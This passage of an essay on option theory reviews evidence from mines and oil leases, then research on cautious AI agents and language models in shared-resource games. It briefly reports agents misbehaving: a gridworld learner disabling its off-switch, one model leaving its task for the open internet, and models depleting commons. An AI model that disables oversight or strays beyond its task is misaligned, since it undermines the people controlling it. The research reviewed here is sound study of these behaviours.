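Most of these effects, including that of fixed costs, are in the direction that option theory predicts. Moel and Tufano use fixed costs as a rough measure of what it costs to maintain a closed mine, and a firm has less reason to close a mine if maintaining it will be expensive. Larger reserves also made a mine more likely to be open. The measures of closing and reopening costs had no clear effect, perhaps because they were poor measures.

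Whether a mine was open the year before makes by far the largest difference to whether it is open now. This hysteresis is weak evidence of foresight, because managers who dislike change would also leave open mines open and closed mines closed. Moel and Tufano acknowledge that an analyst could treat this reluctance as an extra closing cost in the model. Gold price volatility is a better test, since a manager who only compares average revenue with average cost would ignore it. Its effect on open mines is in the direction expected if managers look ahead, but it is small. All the mines also faced much the same gold market in any one year, so ten years of data contain few independent changes in volatility.

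Moel and Tufano also used the data up to 1996 to predict which mines would be open in 1997. The option model was right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for assuming that nothing would change, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model correctly predicted 78% of the changes, all of which the simpler assumption missed by definition.

In one important departure from the standard model, which treats each mine separately, firms were more likely to keep a mine open if their other mines had low costs. In a typical case, a mine that was open the year before had a 37% chance of staying open if its owner had no other gold mines, and a 65% chance if its owner had several. Sharing equipment between nearby mines doesn't seem to explain this, because mines in other states or provinces mattered as much as those close by. Managers may have used profits from good mines to put off the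 unpleasant job of closing a bad one. The number of owners and the distance to the company's headquarters made no measurable difference.

The draft says that the data give "strong support" to the option model, but the version published in 2002 calls the model only "a useful descriptor" of what the mines did.

### Mines and wells that only look temporarily closed

Some firms may never have meant to reopen their closed mines. In the United States, declaring a mine abandoned apparently obliges its owner to restore the land, so a firm has a reason to call the mine temporarily closed. Moel and Tufano repeated their analysis without 46 mines that still had reserves but had produced no gold for at least two years, and the main results hardly changed.

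The problem is more serious for oil and gas wells in Canada. In *A Dynamic Model of Cleanup*, Muehlenbachs (2013) estimated how likely owners were to restart closed wells, given uncertain prices and output. She concluded that firms widely use temporary closure to avoid cleanup costs.

Postponing an expensive clean-up can be worthwhile even if the well is worthless. At 5% interest, a clean-up that costs $100,000 today costs only about $38,000 in today's money if the firm puts it off for 20 years. Many owners of idle wells may therefore be keeping open the option not to pay for the clean-up, rather than the option to produce. This is a difficulty for the sign claim, because the records look the same in both cases.

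### Deadlines and neighbours

An American oil or gas lease usually gives a firm between three and ten years to drill a productive well. A firm that does so keeps the lease for as long as production continues and can drill more wells whenever it likes. Otherwise, it loses the lease. Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, studied leases in the Haynesville Shale, a gas field in Louisiana where an average well cost about $10 million. They found that firms drilled unusually many wells in the last months before leases expired, and that many leases had just one well, drilled shortly before the deadline.

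Their estimates imply that firms expected to lose money on some of these wells. Drilling them can still be sensible. Suppose a firm expects to lose $1 million on its first well, but drilling it preserves the right to drill more wells later, and that right is worth $3 million today. The firm should drill. To keep its options open, it uses up gas and spends money it can't recover, much as the New Horizons team burned fuel early to have more left later.

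The lease can also make a firm wait longer. Landowners in the Haynesville typically receive 20% to 25% of the revenue, while the firm pays all the costs. If a well costs $10 million and its gas is worth $12 million, the firm and the landowner would together gain $2 million from drilling. But with a 25% royalty, the firm would receive only $9 million, so it waits for a better price. Because royalties cause delay, Herrnstadt and colleagues find that a deadline can raise the combined gain, though in their main simulation it recovers only 7.3% of the gain lost to a 25% royalty. An observer who had not read the lease would think the firm patient when it waited because of the royalty, and reckless when it drilled to meet the deadline.

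It is harder to tell whether rivals make owners act sooner. Kellogg's Texas evidence comes from fields with a single operator, where no neighbour was draining the same oil. In *Real Option Exercise*, Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020) found that shale gas firms were much more likely to drill when nearby firms did. Nearby firms' behaviour was as important as volatility in explaining when firms drilled.

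The firms could be racing their neighbours, but they could also be learning from them. The projects were extra wells in areas where drilling had already begun, so a neighbour probably could not take the opportunity away. But a neighbour's well may show how much gas the rock holds, just as the forest owner learns from the botanists' report what her plants are worth. A firm that has been waiting for this information has less reason to wait once the neighbour has drilled. Firms may also be imitating their neighbours, which would require no thought about the value of waiting.

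### Foresight or survival

Firms that handle their options badly may go bankrupt and disappear from the records. Suppose 1,000 firms each adopt an investment rule by chance. Half invest as soon as a project is worth more than it costs, and the other half always wait until it is worth twice its cost. If 10% of the hasty firms and 3% of the patient ones fail each year, about 61 hasty firms and 272 patient ones will be left after 20 years. An economist who studied the survivors would find that 82% of them followed something close to the best policy, although none had worked it out.

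This example can't fully explain Kellogg's result, because a firm that always waits for the same multiple of its costs won't respond when volatility changes. Selection could favour firms that do respond, since he found that failing to adjust is expensive, but something must still prompt the firm to adjust at the right time. A manager may put off doubtful wells whenever the market seems unsettled, an adviser may recommend waiting, or a bank may stop lending.

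Option prices explain drilling better than past price swings do, which makes it less likely that firms followed the crudest rules of thumb. But this doesn't show that anyone at an oil firm made a good forecast. Options traders may have done the forecasting, and firms, advisers and banks could all see the resulting prices.

Researchers could test the role of selection by comparing new firms with established ones, or by studying the early decisions of firms that later failed. If new firms respond to volatility as well as established ones do, survival can't be the main explanation. Moel and Tufano included mines that had closed for good, so their sample isn't limited to surviving mines. But it includes only mines that someone had been willing to pay to build, so some selection had already taken place.

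## Tests of trained AI systems

Drilling records don't show whether anyone at an oil firm reasoned about the value of waiting. Researchers who train an AI system know what they rewarded, so they can check whether the system becomes cautious without being rewarded for caution. In the simplest tests it did not, and the researchers had to add caution themselves.

### The box in the corner

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested a simulated agent in a *gridworld*, a small map on which it moves one square at a time. A box stands between the agent and a goal square. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it later.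 The agent was trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and it learned to take the short route.

Krakovna and colleagues then subtracted β × d from the agent's reward, where d measures lost options:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over s of max( R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 if the agent can never get there to 1 if it is already there. The current state is sₜ, and s′ is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing. The formula averages the loss over all |S| states, and Krakovna and colleagues call it *relative reachability*.

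Suppose, using invented figures, that pushing the box into the corner puts 60% of states out of reach, while pushing it to the right puts 20% out of reach but takes two more moves. With β at 10, the agent would lose 6 points by pushing the box into the corner and 4 by taking the longer route (2 for the unreachable states and 2 for the extra moves), so it takes the longer route. With β at 1, it would lose 0.6 points with the corner and 2.2 with the longer route, so it pushes the box into the corner again.

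In the experiment, agents with this penalty behaved almost perfectly. But Krakovna and colleagues, who already knew the right behaviour, set how cautious the agent would be by trying eight values of β and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of safe behaviour that the agent never saw.

They also had to decide what the agent should preserve. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents that lost points for every state they could no longer reach from the start took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Agents that compared the world with what would have happened if they had done nothing left the sushi alone. Penalising a loss of empowerment instead would not help, because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent could replace the sushi with a vase, let the vase break, and have as much empowerment as before.

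### Random goals as a safeguard

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that designers often reward the wrong thing and correct their mistake later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken something needed for the right goal. Like the forest owner, the designers will learn later which options they want, but the agent doesn't expect to learn anything that will change its present reward.

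Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under extra function i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the penalty's weight. If the Q values for three extra functions are 10, 6 and 4 when the agent does nothing, and 4, 6 and 2 after it pushes a crate into a corner, the changes total 8 and the do-nothing values total 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the push is 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

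Turner and colleagues drew the extra functions at random, so none described a side effect to avoid. They normally used 30 functions, but five were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, an idea later made precise as POWER. The full version of the method, which had a perfect model of its world, got the best possible outcome in all five gridworlds. An ordinary Q-learner did so in two. In the other three, it pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a pedestrian and disabled an off-switch.

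Too much caution stops the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can't pursue any of the extra functions, so finishing incurs the full penalty λ. When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts λ while the agent is running, with the aim of limiting how often bad outcomes happen over the long term.

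The ordinary learner kept its own path to the goal open because its reward depended on that, but its reward did not depend on where it left the crate. We can expect an agent trained on a task to keep the options that the task needs and to destroy others whenever that saves it a step. This agrees with the narrower version of the convergence claim that the theorems support. The theorems also suggest that an agent would spare a vase under most reward functions, but the designers did not choose this one at random. They wrote it to describe one task and left out everything else they cared about.

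### Measuring the influence of language models

Unlike gridworld agents, which learn only from reward, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and might have picked up caution from it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) adapts empowerment to agents that read and write text, to study how much control they have over their surroundings.

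The method collects many runs and trains a neural network to estimate which later observations are likely to follow the present one, once from the observation alone and once from the observation and the agent's action together. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the action reveals about the future. For example, if a later page has a 25% chance given only the present page, and is certain once we know which link the agent clicked, the click conveyed 2 bits of information. The network first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" can count as the same place.

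Klyubin and colleagues measured the most information an agent's actions *could* convey. Song and colleagues measured the information its actual choices convey, which they call *effective empowerment*. This measure reflects the options an agent uses rather than those it keeps, so an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation scores zero, however many options it has.

Estimates of effective empowerment were close to the true values in a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated. Agents that reasoned in writing before each move scored higher on effective empowerment and earned more reward. In the gridworld, removing the written reasoning cut the estimate from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

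Results from realistic tasks are less consistent. Song and colleagues tested four models in WebArena, a set of imitation websites, on four kinds of site. The estimate closely followed reward on three of them, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but showed no clear relation to it on shopping sites. The correlation across the pooled results was only 0.39. On discussion sites, the model Qwen scored high partly because in 40% of its runs it left for the real internet, where it saw many new pages and did none of its task. In a customer-service test called τ-bench, the largest of three models had more effective empowerment than the others when handling airline bookings but less when handling shop orders, where the smaller models invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages.

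Even a perfect measure of influence wouldn't show that an agent seeks influence. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could do its work as a shop's administrator. Its estimated influence was much higher when it typed valid login details than when it typed invalid ones. But it would have typed the same details whether it wanted administrator access for its own sake or only to do its task. To distinguish these motives, researchers could offer access that the task doesn't require and that takes extra steps to get.

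### Sharing a lake

Tests with shared resources bear more directly on conservation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over a year. If the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets 20 tons on average.

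Piatti and colleagues also ran versions of the same scenario with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Of the fifteen models, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, but most models never did. Several emptied the lake in the first month of every run. When a model had to choose a catch alone, without discussion, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

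The more capable of these models conserved better. Models that could work out how much the group could safely take also made the resource last longer. All these models are now old, however, and tests from 2026 show a less regular pattern.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled each round. In one version, all four were equals, and each could take up to $30. In another, one agent was a "boss" who chose last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" chose last and could take everything left. The table gives the share of runs, out of five per entry, in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

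| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Borah's game is easier than the 2024 one, so the first column may overstate the progress since then. It pays each agent $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever everyone leaves in the pool, so taking $3 gains an agent only 25 cents in that round. The results with a king, in the last column, are harder to excuse, because even a selfish king should conserve. If each subject takes $15 and the king does the same, the king earns $20 a round, or $240 in all. If he takes the remaining $75 in the first round, he earns $25 and the game is over. With a king, GPT-5's groups did far worse than GPT-4o's, although GPT-5 is newer and generally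 stronger.

### When the resource runs short

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) changed GovSim's fishing game so that each agent needed at least 7 tons a round. An agent that couldn't cover this from its catch or savings had to leave the game. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When the lake could supply 50 tons a round and the five agents needed 35 in total, 52.5% of runs lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving. This rose to 75% when agents could write and vote on laws, but the increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

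In a second version, the lake slowly shrank until it could supply only 32.5 tons. The group could still survive if it saved fish in the good rounds. Only 5% of runs succeeded, with or without laws. The test left no room for error, because the total supply over the 12 rounds exactly equalled the agents' needs.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did more to separate bad planning from rivalry. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest at a middling level. Each copy was told to keep its own supply going, and the copies couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when the copies' total demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the copies requested on average 21% more than the rate in the early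 rounds, and within five to seven rounds the reserve was below the level at which it refilled fastest.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would sustain the shared reserve, even though rivals often have good reason to use up a shared stock quickly. The models therefore failed by the standard of their own instructions. They behaved as if they were impatient, but an agent that misjudged how fast the reserve refilled would behave the same way.

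It isn't clear that models conserve better when they are more capable or reason for longer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models free-ride in games where each player decides how much to give to a common fund. But in Rehm's harshest version, where the lake could no longer feed all five agents, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups survived by voting to remove members. Both results make sense if reasoning helps a model find what its situation rewards, whether or not that is restraint. Many of the models in the 2026 tests are smaller, cheaper versions, so the strongest current systems might do better.

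### Reasoning, imitation and instruction

A model that leaves fish in the lake may have worked out that this serves its goal. It may also be repeating what people usually write about overfishing, or following a hint in its prompt. Researchers can tell these causes apart only by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

If a model is reasoning from its goal, it should conserve less when conserving matters less. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a test of this in which players pay into a shared pool over several rounds. If the pool misses its target, they all lose their savings with probability p. Suppose a player has 40, and the group will reach its target only if she pays 20. Paying leaves her with 20 for certain, while refusing leaves her with 40 × (1 − p) on average, so she should pay only if p is above 50%. A model that pays the same at 10%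 and at 90% isn't making this calculation, and the paper calls such behaviour a "default".

The end of a game provides another test, because a stock has no use after the last round. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little at first and a large share in the final round. This well-timed switch from saving to spending is stronger evidence of reasoning than steady moderation would be.

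Other results suggest imitation. GovSim's lake, pasture and river scenarios use the same arithmetic, yet models did better with the lake. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is simpler to think about because it involves only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. Another possibility is that models have read more about overfishing. *Social Priors* (2026) tests the influence of training more directly by giving models additional prosocial or antisocial training before they run the fishery.

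*Kant-Q* (2026) trained five Q-learners in GovSim's fishery on reward alone, with no human text. Learners that each pursued their own reward emptied the lake in the first month. Each tried to catch about 48 tons, so no single learner could have saved the lake by holding back. Learners that evaluated each catch as if all five would take the same amount settled on 10 tons and kept the lake full. Restraint therefore doesn't require human text, but in this test it came from a rule that the designers had built into the learning method, not from reward alone.

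Piatti and colleagues gave agents the same rule as an instruction, adding a sentence to each agent's memory about how much the group could take before the stock would shrink. Resources then lasted four months longer on average. This shows that models can use the information, but not that they would have worked it out themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the added sentence out of its version of GovSim because it gives agents the reasoning from outside.

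A sentence about motives can matter even more. Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would remove them from the group when the lake could no longer feed everyone. With no added note, they accepted removal 34% of the time. With the same lake, law and models, a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

These lakes, pools and reserves all refill, and the agents usually share them. A test with one agent and a fixed budget, such as 100 paid searches for a research task, would show more clearly whether a model can ration something that runs out. To test how agents handle irreversible actions, researchers could ask one to free up disk space and tell it in half the runs that a backup exists. An agent that reasons about irreversibility should delete files readily when it knows of a backup and check first otherwise. One that follows a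 habit or a blanket instruction to be careful would check equally often in both cases.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for several games, including one in which players harvest a shared resource for 20 rounds. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for a selfish one. For two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the type of prompt made much less difference in the harvesting game than in the others. This may be because restraint in that game also benefits a selfish player, who needs the resource to last.

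Willis and colleagues then simulated a population of users who copied the choices of people whose AI assistants earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off.
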